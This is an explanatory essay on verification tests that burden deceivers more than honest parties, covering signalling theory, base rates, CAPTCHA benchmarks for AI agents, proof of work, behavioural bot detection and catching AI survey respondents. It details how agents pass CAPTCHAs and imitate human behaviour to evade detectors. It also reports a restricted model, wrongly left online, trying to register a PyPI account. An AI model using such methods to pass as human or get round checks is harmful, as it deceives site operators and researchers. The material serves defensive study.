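# Challenges That Are Cheap for Honest Parties and Costly for Deceivers in AI Oversight

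## What makes a test cheap for the honest and costly for a deceiver?

A test can separate honest people from impostors without detecting any lies if it is harder for impostors to pass. Shops use such tests when, for example, a seventeen-year-old tries to buy beer with a borrowed driving licence. The California Department of Alcoholic Beverage Control, in *Checking Identification*, advises sellers who doubt a card to ask which month its holder was born in. The real owner says "March" without thinking, but someone who has memorised the card has learned a string of digits, so the agency treats an answer in digits as a probable lie. The State of Maine, in *Fraudulent Identifications*, suggests asking for the buyer's star sign and year of graduation, which must both fit the printed birth date. It also advises sellers to ask for a second document, which few people with a fake one carry, and to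 announce that they are calling the police, at which point most people with a fake leave.

An adult customer loses perhaps ten seconds to all this. The teenager needs a prepared biography, a second forgery and some nerve. (Some adults do give their birth month as a number, so the question will trip a few honest customers too. Neither agency reports how many.)

Several existing and proposed tests are meant to be easy for honest parties and hard for deceivers, whether the deceiver is a person using AI or the model itself. Websites use CAPTCHAs, automated puzzles that should be easy for people and hard for software. Banks use liveness checks, which test whether a camera or microphone is capturing a real person at that moment. Researchers have proposed ways to supervise models that may know more than their supervisors, including debates between two models, linked questions whose answers should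 agree, and tasks on which deliberate failure looks different from real inability.

Four terms cover all of these cases. The honest party is the person or system that is what it claims to be, or believes what it says. The deceiver tries to pass the same test under a false claim. The verifier sets the challenge and judges the result. The cost gap is how much more passing costs the deceiver than it costs the honest party, counting time, money, computation and risk.

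Software can be called a deceiver without assuming that it wants to mislead. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), takes its definition from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. A model that merely gets a fact wrong is not deceptive under this definition, because it gains nothing from the mistake. The benefit requirement matters for testing because a cost can deter only a party that weighs it against some gain.

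### Signalling, screening and separation

Economists worked out the logic of such tests while studying job markets. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how an employer can tell able applicants from the rest when everyone would claim to be able. He answered that education can signal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to acquire than others do.

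In his example, a worker in Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a worker in Group II is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a Group I worker *y*, in money and effort, and a Group II worker half as much. The employer sets a bar, *k*, and pays 2 to anyone who reaches it and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by stopping between zero and *k* or by going past *k*, so each applicant chooses either zero or *k*. Group I chooses zero if 1 > 2 − *k*, and Group II chooses *k* if 2 − *k*/2 > 1. Both hold when 1 < *k* < 2, and the outcome then confirms the employer's guess, because everyone who reaches *k* is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1.

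A test separates honest parties from deceivers when passing costs honest parties less than they gain from it and costs deceivers more than they gain. Economists call the opposite outcome pooling, where everyone makes the same choice and the tester learns nothing from it.

A test can cost deceivers more than honest parties and still fail to separate them. In Spence's model, if the bar is 0.8, education still costs Group I twice what it costs Group II, but the reward exceeds both costs, so everyone gets the diploma. If the bar is above 2, no one does. Within the range that separates the groups, raising the bar only hurts the more able Group II, who need more education to prove the same thing. A sensible verifier therefore sets the bar just high enough to keep deceivers out. The stakes matter as much as the difficulty, because questions that deter a teenager who wants one beer may not deter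 a fraudster who wants a bank account.

In signalling, the informed side moves first, as Spence's applicants do when they choose how much education to get. In screening, the uninformed side sets the terms and watches who accepts them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) illustrates screening with insurance. A company that cannot see who is accident-prone offers full cover at a high premium and a cheaper policy that leaves part of any loss with the customer. People who expect accidents choose full cover, which reveals their higher risk. Age checks and CAPTCHAs are also screening, since the verifier writes the challenge, and whether they work depends on the same two-part condition.

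The Handicap Principle, an influential idea in biology, held that a signal is trustworthy only if it heavily burdens honest senders, as the peacock's train does. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested this on 196 students in Budapest. Senders had a hidden quality, high or low, and chose one of two meaningless symbols to send. A receiver then decided whether to give the sender a prize worth 1,200 forints, and did well only by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing the others. In the treatments designed to make high- and low-quality senders choose different symbols, one symbol cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the other, but cost high-quality senders only 200 more. The prize was between these two amounts, as Spence's condition requires.

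Senders used the symbols honestly 71% of the time in those treatments, compared with 56% when the more expensive symbol cost everyone 1,500 forints more and 49% when both symbols cost the same. It made no significant difference whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the stronger symbol, paid nothing, or received 100 for using it. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proved the matching mathematical result for a broad class of signalling games: honest signals can be free at equilibrium, or even profitable, for those who send them. Test designers can therefore shrink the burden on honest parties towards zero while keeping the deceiver's high. But the experiment with students also shows that theory is an imperfect guide to behaviour. Even with the right incentives, receivers judged senders correctly only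 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random.

Separation can also break down in a real market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied written job applications on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work. Before language models spread, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted who would finish the job. After language models made tailoring nearly effortless, employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion.

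Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site before and after it launched a one-click tool for writing applications in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so applicants who still tailored their own letters got less credit for the work. Employers turned to reputation scores, which are based on past jobs, so newcomers lack them.

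It is less clear how much harm this did. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market with no written signals and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, with average wages 5% lower. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or total hiring, but their data stop five months after the launch.

### What one pass costs

Spence's applicants can be sure of reaching the bar if they pay. Most tests give a deceiver only some chance of passing, so the relevant cost is the expected cost of one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost per pass is the cost of one attempt divided by *p*. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) sets out this formula to price correct answers from language models, but it applies to anyone who can try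 repeatedly.

A low success rate protects the verifier only if attempts are expensive or limited in number. Suppose a program passes a test 1% of the time and each attempt costs a hundredth of a cent. A pass then costs one cent on average, so the test deters nobody who stands to gain more than that, even though it blocks 99% of attempts.

A verifier can make a test cheap for honest parties and costly for deceivers by charging for each failure. A party that passes with probability *p* fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average for each pass. If each failure costs $5, the program, which passes 1% of the time, fails 99 times per pass and pays $495, while an honest party who passes 95% of the time pays about 26 cents. The charge per failure is the same for both, so the whole gap comes from how often each fails. Maine's advice about the police has the same effect, except that the teenager faces a risk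 instead of a charge.

### What a failed test proves

Repetition is another way to widen the gap. Let honest parties pass a single challenge 95% of the time and deceivers 50%, and require five independent challenges in a row. The chance of passing all five is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77%, for an honest party, and 0.5 to the fifth power, or 3%, for a deceiver. The deceiver now needs 32 tries on average, against 1.3 for the honest party. (If tries are free, 32 of them are free too.)

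The verifier wrongly accepts 3% of deceivers (false accepts) and wrongly rejects 23% of honest parties (false rejects).

Now suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 1%, or 100, are deceivers. About 97 of the deceivers fail at least one challenge, but so do about 2,240 of the 9,900 honest applicants. Only about 1 in 25 of those who fail is a deceiver, so a verifier who treats each failure as proof of deceit will usually be wrong. The test works much better for deciding whom to admit, since only about 3 of the roughly 7,660 people who pass are deceivers.

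This result is due to the base rate, the share of deceivers among everyone tested. If 10% of applicants were deceivers, about a third of those rejected by the same test, with the same error rates, would be deceivers.

A verifier can trade one error for the other by changing how many of the five challenges an applicant must pass. With 1% deceivers the results are:

| Passes required | Honest parties rejected | Deceivers accepted | Deceivers among the rejected |
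|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 23% | 3% | 4% |
| At least four | 2% | 19% | 27% |
| At least three | 0.1% | 50% | 81% |

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A website that loses a sale with every false reject may prefer the middle row, while someone guarding a dangerous system may prefer the top row and run a slower second check on everyone who fails the first.

Researchers often summarize a detector with the area under the curve (AUC), a single number that does not depend on the choice of cut-off. The curve plots the share of deceivers caught against the share of honest parties wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. The AUC equals the chance that the detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If the score is the number of failed challenges, the AUC is 0.725 with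 one challenge and 0.96 with five.

The test had a high AUC of 0.96, even though 96% of the parties that failed it were honest. AUC measures how well a test ranks one deceiver against one honest party, so it doesn't reflect how rare deceivers are or the cost of an attempt. Acting on a reported AUC also requires the base rate of deceivers and the error rates at the cut-off in use.

These figures assume the five challenges are independent, which real ones may not be. Suppose the pass rate is 50% because half of all deceivers have a tool that always works and the other half always fail. Then the same half will pass whether there is one challenge or fifty. Likewise, an honest applicant with poor eyesight may fail every picture puzzle. Repeating a challenge helps only to the extent that each round tests something the previous rounds did not.

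### Where the extra cost comes from

A test can be harder on a deceiver than on an honest party for several reasons, and one test may combine them. A test of ability makes the deceiver buy or build a skill that the honest party already has, as a CAPTCHA is meant to do to software. A question about private information is easy for its rightful owner, while an impostor has to research the answer or guess. A limit on accounts or attempts forces a deceiver who needs many of them to obtain many identities, while an honest party needs only one. The threat of punishment adds an expected loss to each attempt, and the loss is larger for whoever is more likely to fail. Follow-up questions force a deceiver to keep inventing answers that fit everything already said, while an honest party can answer from what it remembers or believes.

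## Do CAPTCHAs still cost software more than they cost people?

In a CAPTCHA, the verifier is a website, the honest party is a person who wants to open an account or buy a ticket, and the deceiver is a program that tries to pass as a person, often thousands of times. How much more the puzzle burdens the program than the person depends on how much it costs to give the program the skill to solve it.

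Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford gave CAPTCHAs a theoretical basis in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003). They modelled it on cryptography, where a code can stay secure as long as nobody finds a fast way to factor large numbers. A CAPTCHA relies instead on an unsolved problem in AI, such as reading badly distorted words. Most people must pass the test, and anyone with a program that passes it often must be able to turn that program into a solution to the underlying problem. They also wanted the code that generates the puzzles to be public, so that the difficulty could not depend on a secret.

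They defined a problem as hard if no existing program solved it and AI researchers agreed that writing one would be difficult. They expected either outcome to be useful, because an unsolved problem gives websites a working test and breaking the test advances AI.

The second outcome helps AI researchers but not the website. The definition also ties difficulty to what programs could do and what experts believed at one date. The argument covers only deceivers who use software, but a deceiver can also pay a person to solve the puzzle.

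### From distorted text to interactive puzzles

Early CAPTCHAs showed warped letters that the software of the time could not read. Neural networks later came to read warped text more accurately than people do, so websites switched to photographs and asked visitors to pick out every bus or traffic light (Liu, Luo and colleagues, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, 2026). Image recognition then improved as well, and by 2016 a program could solve 71% of the picture challenges in Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, *Robot Visions*, 2026).

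Companies such as Arkose Labs moved to small games in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons. These worked until multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, could follow the instructions. The newest solvers are agents, models that look at screenshots of a browser and click, drag and type.

Software can also get past CAPTCHAs by using paid human solvers, which requires none of this progress. A customer's program sends puzzles to a commercial service, which passes them to workers and returns their answers. According to older measurements collected in *COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), these services charge 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, take from a few seconds to some tens of seconds, and get 80 to 90% right on the first try. Dividing price by accuracy gives an expected cost of roughly 0.6 to 2.5 cents per pass.

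As long as a person can solve a puzzle in seconds, a deceiver never has to pay more than the solving services charge, no matter how hard the puzzle is for software. An honest visitor may well lose more than that in time, since ten seconds is worth about 4 cents at $15 an hour. (The services presumably hire people who earn far less.) The test can still separate visitors who gain different amounts by passing it. A customer who wants an account will spend ten seconds on it, while a spammer who expects to earn a tenth of a cent from each account won't pay two cents to open one. But a CAPTCHA doesn't protect against abuse that earns more per pass than the services charge.

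When a worker hired to solve a CAPTCHA passes it, the test correctly identifies the solver as a person, but it doesn't show whether a person is behind the account, which is what the website's operator wanted to know.

### What a pass costs software

In 2025 several groups tested how well general-purpose models solve CAPTCHAs. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo and colleagues gave 225 puzzles of 20 types to people and to browser agents. People solved 93.3%, and the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. Teoh and colleagues built a solver called Halligan on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles (60.7%) across 26 types. Sivakorn and Gottlieb put Halligan's cost at 2.4 cents per puzzle attempted, or about 4 cents per puzzle solved. In *MCA-Bench*, by Wu and colleagues, models trained separately on each puzzle type scored above 96% on simple types and as low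 as 2.5% on some interactive ones.

Wang and colleagues measured delay and price as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether an attack is profitable. They gave seven models the images and instructions for 18 of the puzzle types in *Open CaptchaWorld*. The strongest model, GPT-5, got 59% right on the first try. Average accuracy across the seven models was above 40% on eleven types, which mostly involved recognising or matching things. It was below 20% on six types: adding up dice, clicking icons in a given order, placing a dot at a described spot, picking out an area, selecting patches of an image, and matching a rotation.

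Websites usually allow a few retries, which make the solver much more likely to pass. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Three tries raise a 40% chance to 78% and a 60% chance to 94%. Wang and colleagues mostly calculated their retry figures from this formula and checked them on only some puzzle types.

They then calculated the expected cost of a pass by multiplying the price of one GPT-5 call by the expected number of calls. On the easy types, a pass cost less than 10 cents and took tens of seconds, about as long as a human service might take. On the six hard types, a pass cost ten to a hundred times as much.

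In late 2025, a deceiver who met a hard puzzle could pay a person 2 cents to solve it instead of using software. Hard puzzles raised the price of using software, but they could not raise the price of passing above what human solving services charged.

The estimates for the hard types are also rough. The collection has only about fifteen puzzles per type, so a model that would pass one time in ten could easily score zero. GPT-5 never passed the rotation puzzle with instructions alone, but passed half the time once the prompt included two worked examples. Scores on the other five types changed little or not at all. Wang and colleagues concluded that those five were the best candidates for long-term use.

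The cost of using software to solve the CAPTCHA that most people encounter has since fallen to almost nothing. In September 2026 Sivakorn and Gottlieb reported that free models running on an ordinary laptop passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. They used browsers with no history and no Google account so that the service would always show a puzzle. The models solved only 58% of individual challenges of one kind and 43.5% of the other. The session rate is presumably so much higher because a session offers several challenges, and a failed one delays the program by a few seconds.

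An honest visitor to those sites still spends the same ten seconds or so. The deceiver spends some electricity.

### Puzzles designed to defeat agents

Some designers have responded by looking for tasks that agents still do badly. Liu and colleagues reported that, around the start of 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro passed every puzzle of one older type in *Open CaptchaWorld*, and 80 to 90% of a harder type in which the solver makes a swap to complete a row in a grid. They then invented new types. One hides a circle in visual noise so that it is visible only when it moves. Others ask for the number of holes in a shape, or for the top face of a die after it has rolled along a path.

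The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, passed 5.9% of the new puzzles. Regular computer users with a background in computing passed 98.8%, taking 31 seconds on average. Eight people without that background passed 85.2%, and one of them, who was in their eighties, passed 67%. The false reject rate for ordinary visitors may therefore be closer to 15% than to 1%.

The score is low partly because Liu and colleagues kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and cheap model, passed less than 30% of a pilot set and people passed more than 90%. The result shows that such puzzles exist and that several leading models shared the weakness in early 2026, but not how models do on visual puzzles in general.

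Liu and colleagues also argue from GPT-5.2's results that the cost would ruin an attacker, but an attacker would choose the model with the lowest cost per pass. GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 to run on 135 puzzles and passed eight, or about $390 per pass. Gemini 3 Flash cost $6.50 to run on all 519 puzzles and passed 3.2%, or about 40 cents per pass, roughly a thousandth as much. With a short hint for each puzzle type, its pass rate doubled to 6.4%, and on the type that asks visitors to click red dots as they appear, it rose from 15% to 100%. A website that serves many types of puzzle at random therefore has to consider the weakest type as well as the average.

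Even 40 cents is far more than a human service charges, so these puzzles restored a cost gap between software and people, but not between deceivers and honest visitors.

Another way to make a puzzle harder for agents is to change its surroundings or its rules. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, short for Humanity's Last Line of Verification, tested eight models in June 2026 on ten families of puzzles. They ran each on a plain page and on a page cluttered with irrelevant content. For some families they also made a harder version, or checked whether the agent's clicks and drags fitted the way a solver is supposed to work. The three strongest models scored as follows:

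| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder version | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88% on plain pages for the same eight families that have the extra check, so the check removed most of its successes. The model could often work out the answer but not produce a record of clicks that the checker would accept. The test therefore depends less on the puzzle and more on how behaviour is scored, which the next section covers. Song and colleagues list no human scores beside these results, so their results don't show how many honest people a harder version or a check on actions would turn away.

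### Models released since the summer of 2026

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai et al., November 2026) describes the older CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved and introduces 125 new kinds of puzzle that require understanding a three-dimensional scene. A visitor might have to move a sofa around the corner of a corridor, or tap every pumpkin that is mostly hidden behind something else. Each puzzle comes in three versions, has no time limit, and shows every clue on the screen.

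GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the test, solved 74.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 57.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 44.5%. Kimi K3, the best of the models whose weights anyone can download, solved 32.0%. People solved 94.1% and took 33 seconds per puzzle. (The people were three of the researchers. They had not helped to build the puzzles, but they may be better at them than the average visitor.)

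These scores come from a medium setting for how long a model reasons before it acts. In tests on one version of each puzzle, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.2% at the highest setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-ranked model, rose from 29.6% at the lowest setting to 74.4% at the highest. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed near 30% at every setting.

The best model scores 20 points below people, but that gap is hard to use to screen out software. Suppose a website requires three different puzzles in a row, and success on each is independent. GPT-6 Astra would pass about 41% of the time, so it would need two or three attempts per pass on average. The same rule would turn away 17% of people.

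The scores also leave out the refusals that a deceiver has to deal with when renting a commercial model. These models sometimes pause for permission before solving a CAPTCHA, so Ding and colleagues told all the models in advance that the user had authorised it.

### Why strong models fail easy puzzles

A CAPTCHA stumped Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is so capable that the company restricts access to it, when the model tried to register an account on PyPI, a public index of Python software (Capelouto, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, 2026). The failure drew wide attention in September 2026, when Anthropic published an account of incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained that it had told Claude it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet.

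Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a press account of the transcript. The puzzle asked for the shape that did not match the others. The model kept rechecking the same images, doubting each conclusion, until the challenge expired and it had to start over. At another point it did not notice that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window and speculated that the test might be "broken by design". Schneier compares this with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had beaten all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game of CAPTCHA-like challenges, and finds it hard to know what to believe.

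A single transcript can't show how often Mythos 5 fails such puzzles, but this one includes both interface problems (losing track of a window and running out of time) and a visual one (being unable to tell which shape is the odd one out).

Interface problems explain many of the failures in the experiments. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. It passed 57% of the puzzles in the four types that submit the answer automatically. In each of the sixteen types that require pressing a submit button, it passed at most 0.5%, mainly because it rarely pressed the button. Zhang and colleagues also cite another benchmark, MirrorCAPTCHA, in which every agent that used a common browser-control framework scored zero on 6 of 18 types. They attribute such failures to the framework, which cannot carry out some fine-grained actions.

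The results on Liu and colleagues' puzzles have a similar weakness. Ten of their 27 types use animated images, and the agents received still screenshots. An agent that sees one frame at a time cannot find a circle that appears only in motion, however good the model behind it is. Changing the software around the model made a difference too. Claude Opus 4.5 passed none of 135 puzzles in one framework, two in another and six in a third. (These are small numbers. In a separate run with the middle framework it passed four.)

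Better tools will remove failures like these, and to some extent they already have. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues read GPT-5's reasoning and found that the model often described the right place but gave coordinates just outside the permitted area. A year later, Ding and colleagues examined 380 failures by the three strongest models in their test and found no misplaced clicks. The two groups used different puzzles, so the comparison is loose, but precise clicking no longer seems to hold the best models back.

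Most of the remaining failures are errors of perception. Ding and colleagues attribute 57% of those 380 failures to misreading the screen, 36% to faulty reasoning about a scene the model had read correctly, and 7% to skipping a frame that held a necessary clue. By far the most common mistake was misjudging depth, size or distance in a flat picture. When asked to rank glasses by how much water they held, a model put the nearest glass first because it looked largest. Taking new screenshots did not fix this. One model straightened a crooked photograph, looked at the result and submitted it as level when it was still three degrees off.

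More reasoning often doesn't help because it starts from a misreading of the picture. Ding and colleagues examined 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models, whose full reasoning they could read. In 68% of the attempts, the decisive mistake appeared within the first two steps. The reasoning questioned the mistaken belief at least once in 89% of the attempts but dropped it in only 7.5%, and in 74% it included a supporting detail that was not on the screen. Mythos 5 instead revised its conclusions repeatedly rather than sticking to the first one. In both cases, the extra reasoning added no new information about the picture.

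This may be why a model that can break into computer systems can also fail to pick out a shape. In much programming work, a model reads text, and a failed attempt returns an error message identifying the problem. A visual puzzle returns only a single verdict at the end, and a model that misreads the image has nothing else to check its reading against.

### Whether the gap will last

Perception is a more serious obstacle than a missing button press, but training reduces it too. A CAPTCHA has to produce endless new puzzles, so that solvers can't memorise the answers, and mark responses automatically, which also makes it a source of practice material. Training on such puzzles raised the small model's score in Zhang and colleagues' experiment from 11.4% to 70.5%, and a further round raised it to 71.7%. People scored 94.1%. Three commercial models from other companies scored between 49.4% and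 69.2% on the same set without this training.

The twenty types in that experiment include all five that Wang and colleagues had recommended for long-term use nine months earlier. Before the further round, four types accounted for about three-fifths of the model's remaining gap with people, which means that it trailed them by roughly 70 points on those four and by about 12 on the other sixteen. So a few kinds of puzzle stayed hard even after direct practice, at least for a model of that size.

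Ding and colleagues ran the same sort of experiment with their three-dimensional puzzles, and the same small model's score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly ahead of the far larger Kimi K3. The model also improved at tasks unrelated to CAPTCHAs. Its score on questions about videos of real rooms rose by 9.9 points, and it did better on three tests of where a robot should reach or grasp. This fits what von Ahn and his colleagues described in 2003, that breaking a puzzle also advances AI. They wanted the puzzle generator to be public, but that has a drawback that matters more now than it did then, because anyone who can run the generator can train a model on its output.

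These experiments suggest that new puzzles delay software, and they give no evidence of a visual skill that people have and software cannot acquire. The best agent scored 40% in May 2025 on puzzle types that were largely solved by November 2026. A website that replaces its puzzles faster than software adapts can keep it out for a while, but each new puzzle takes up people's time and wrongly rejects some of them, and anyone willing to pay a human solver can still get in.

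CAPTCHAs also rely on the assumption that all software is deceptive, which is becoming less accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that one failed CAPTCHA can stop an agent's whole task. A customer who asks an agent to book a train ticket is an honest party, but a CAPTCHA that works as intended will block the customer's agent along with a spammer's program.

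## What can replace a puzzle that software can solve?

A puzzle requires skill from a deceiver, and that skill keeps getting easier to obtain. The alternatives require something else, such as computing time, a convincing imitation of human behaviour, or an extra identity.

### Charging computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1993) proposed requiring a sender's computer to compute a moderately hard function before an email goes through. The function should take a lot of work to compute and almost none to check. For example, finding a square root modulo a large prime takes many multiplications, but checking the answer takes one.

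Later systems use hash functions, which turn any text into a string of bits that looks random. The computer has to find a number that, when appended to the text of the challenge, gives a hash starting with, for example, twenty zero bits. Nobody knows a better method than trying one number after another, which takes about a million (2^20) tries on average. The verifier can check the result, called a proof of work, with one calculation.

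Cap (2026) is a free proof-of-work system that websites can run on their own servers. In the sample log on its home page, ordinary browsers finish the work in 1.7 to 3.2 seconds. If the work takes two seconds and a rented processor core costs 3 cents an hour, each request costs less than two thousandths of a cent. A million requests would take 23 days on one core and cost about $17.

Proof of work costs every visitor the same per pass, so it separates visitors only by how much each pass is worth to them. A reader who wants one article won't notice a two-second delay, but a program that earns a thousandth of a cent per page will lose money. Two seconds of computing also costs far less than the cent or so that human CAPTCHA solvers charge. The work would have to take 20 minutes to cost a deceiver one cent in computing.

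Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how much work per message would stop spam. They estimated that a PC would cost a spammer $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want to earn another $1 from it. At 0.1 cents per message, a price advertisers had once paid, the spammer would have to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2. To keep a spammer below that number, each message would have to require at least 43 seconds of work.

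Spammers also hijack other people's computers, so they don't pay for the computing. Laurie and Clayton calculated that if spammers controlled a million machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require almost six minutes of computing per message. The average machine sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, which would take nearly six hours. A machine running all day could therefore send only about four times the average, and in one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than that. Many people switch on a computer just before sending their mail, and judged by hourly rather than daily volume, the scheme would delay as many as 13% of users.

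Website owners have since used the method against AI scrapers, programs that collect pages in bulk. The objection is weaker here because a website can give some visitors harder puzzles than others. Cap gives visitors who send too many requests a puzzle up to ten times harder, which would raise the cost of a million requests from $17 to about $170. But a scraper can avoid the harder puzzles by spreading its requests over many addresses, and operators who use hijacked machines still pay nothing for the computing.

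Fast hardware is another problem. According to Cap, a graphics processor can solve an ordinary hash puzzle 150 times as fast as a normal processor, which would cut the 23 days to under four hours. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003) took up a proposal to base the work on memory access, because memory speeds differ less between machines. Cap instead generates a new hash function for every challenge, and estimates that this reduces the speed advantage to a factor of about two.

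### Looking for signs of automation

Cap also checks whether a program is controlling the visitor's browser. Some signs are crude, such as a flag that automated browsers set by default. Others are statistical, such as mouse paths and typing rhythms that don't look like a person's. An honest visitor does nothing extra, while a deceiver has to remove the flags and imitate the movements. (Honest visitors with unusual software can look suspicious too. In Cap's sample log, someone with a privacy extension gets a harder puzzle.)

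Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five systems that check visitors without showing them a puzzle: Google's reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro, Cloudflare's Turnstile and Roundtable's own Proof of Human. It found significant differences in how well they detected bots and AI agents. Another Roundtable report, *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, found that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect OpenAI's Operator agent. Roundtable sells a competing system, so it has an interest in its rivals' failures.

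hCaptcha reports that it regularly saw attack traffic fall by 70 to 90% in 2026. That figure comes from the seller too, and it isn't a detection rate, because a fall in attacks includes attackers who gave up or went elsewhere.

A more detailed study provides evidence that behaviour can reveal an agent even when its answers don't. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Three of the four researchers work at Proof of Human, a company that shares its name with Roundtable's product.) On 13 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier given only the scores on those tasks had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. One given data on how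 each participant worked, such as the order of clicks on a CAPTCHA or the response to a loss in a gambling game, had an AUC of 0.88.

They then tried to close the gap by training models to behave like people. They measured how many standard deviations a model's behaviour was from the human average on three tasks that a text model can do. The commercial models were 1.07 to 1.65 away. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on 10.7 million human decisions, was 0.44 away, and the classifier labelled it human in 44% of runs, compared with at most 20% for the commercial models. Training directly on the behaviour that the classifier used cut the distance to 0.22, but it rose to 0.66 when a model trained this way was tested on a different task.

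A deceiver who knows what the verifier measures can therefore build a good imitation, but may have to do more work when the test changes. The classifier had not been trained on data from Centaur or the newly trained models, so a verifier who kept it up to date might catch more of them.

### Tests that software does too well on

A CAPTCHA assumes that people can do something software can't. In *Are they human?*, Schug and Lake (2026) instead looked for software that performs too well. They used serial recall, in which a participant sees a list of items and repeats it in order. People can hold only a few items in mind. By fitting a model of human memory to the answers, they could tell online participants from language models, even after instructing the language models to imitate human memory limits.

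To pass such a test, a model has to make the kinds of mistakes people make, so making it more capable doesn't help. Human mistakes follow patterns. For example, people remember the start and end of a list better than the middle, and they swap items. Imitating these patterns takes data on human errors and a way to reproduce them.

Cruder tests of the same kind are easy to beat. Survey researchers sometimes ask respondents to do something almost no person could do, such as recite the US Constitution word for word, and suspect anyone who succeeds. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that answers surveys as an invented person with a given age, income and education. It ran on o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, with a prompt of about 500 words. The agent declined 97.7% of the nearly impossible requests, but it named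 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent.

Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, used eleven questions from research on biases in human judgment. One question is how many different committees of two can be formed from ten people. A model can calculate the answer, 45, while a person in a hurry may guess. Nobody has to get the answers right or wrong to pass, because a classifier looks for the patterns typical of people and of models. The researchers trained it on answers from 914 people, twelve language models and a rebuilt version of Westwood's agent, each time leaving out one system and testing on that system. The average AUC was 0.993, and 0.983 for the rebuilt agent. Three questions worked as well as all eleven, so the burden on honest people is small.

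However, the twelve models were not set up to pass as people. Westwood's agent was, but he wrote its prompt before this test existed. A deceiver who knew the questions could copy a real participant's answers with almost no effort. Dgani and colleagues suggest rotating questions from a larger pool, which would force the deceiver to imitate human judgment in general rather than copy a few known answers.

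### What an undetected survey response costs

Online surveys have long included attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch people who click without reading. Reading carefully takes little effort for honest people or for a language model. Westwood's agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at such checks. When asked to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

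In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested twelve checks to see which still work. They tried them on 211 people who took the survey in person, several kinds of AI agent, and respondents from seven online platforms. Five checks caught many agents and few people. These were typing patterns, tasks too hard for people, reCAPTCHA v3, and two instructions hidden in transparent text that only software would read. Typing patterns alone caught every commercial agent that had only simple instructions, and flagged none of the 211 people. Of those people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five checks.

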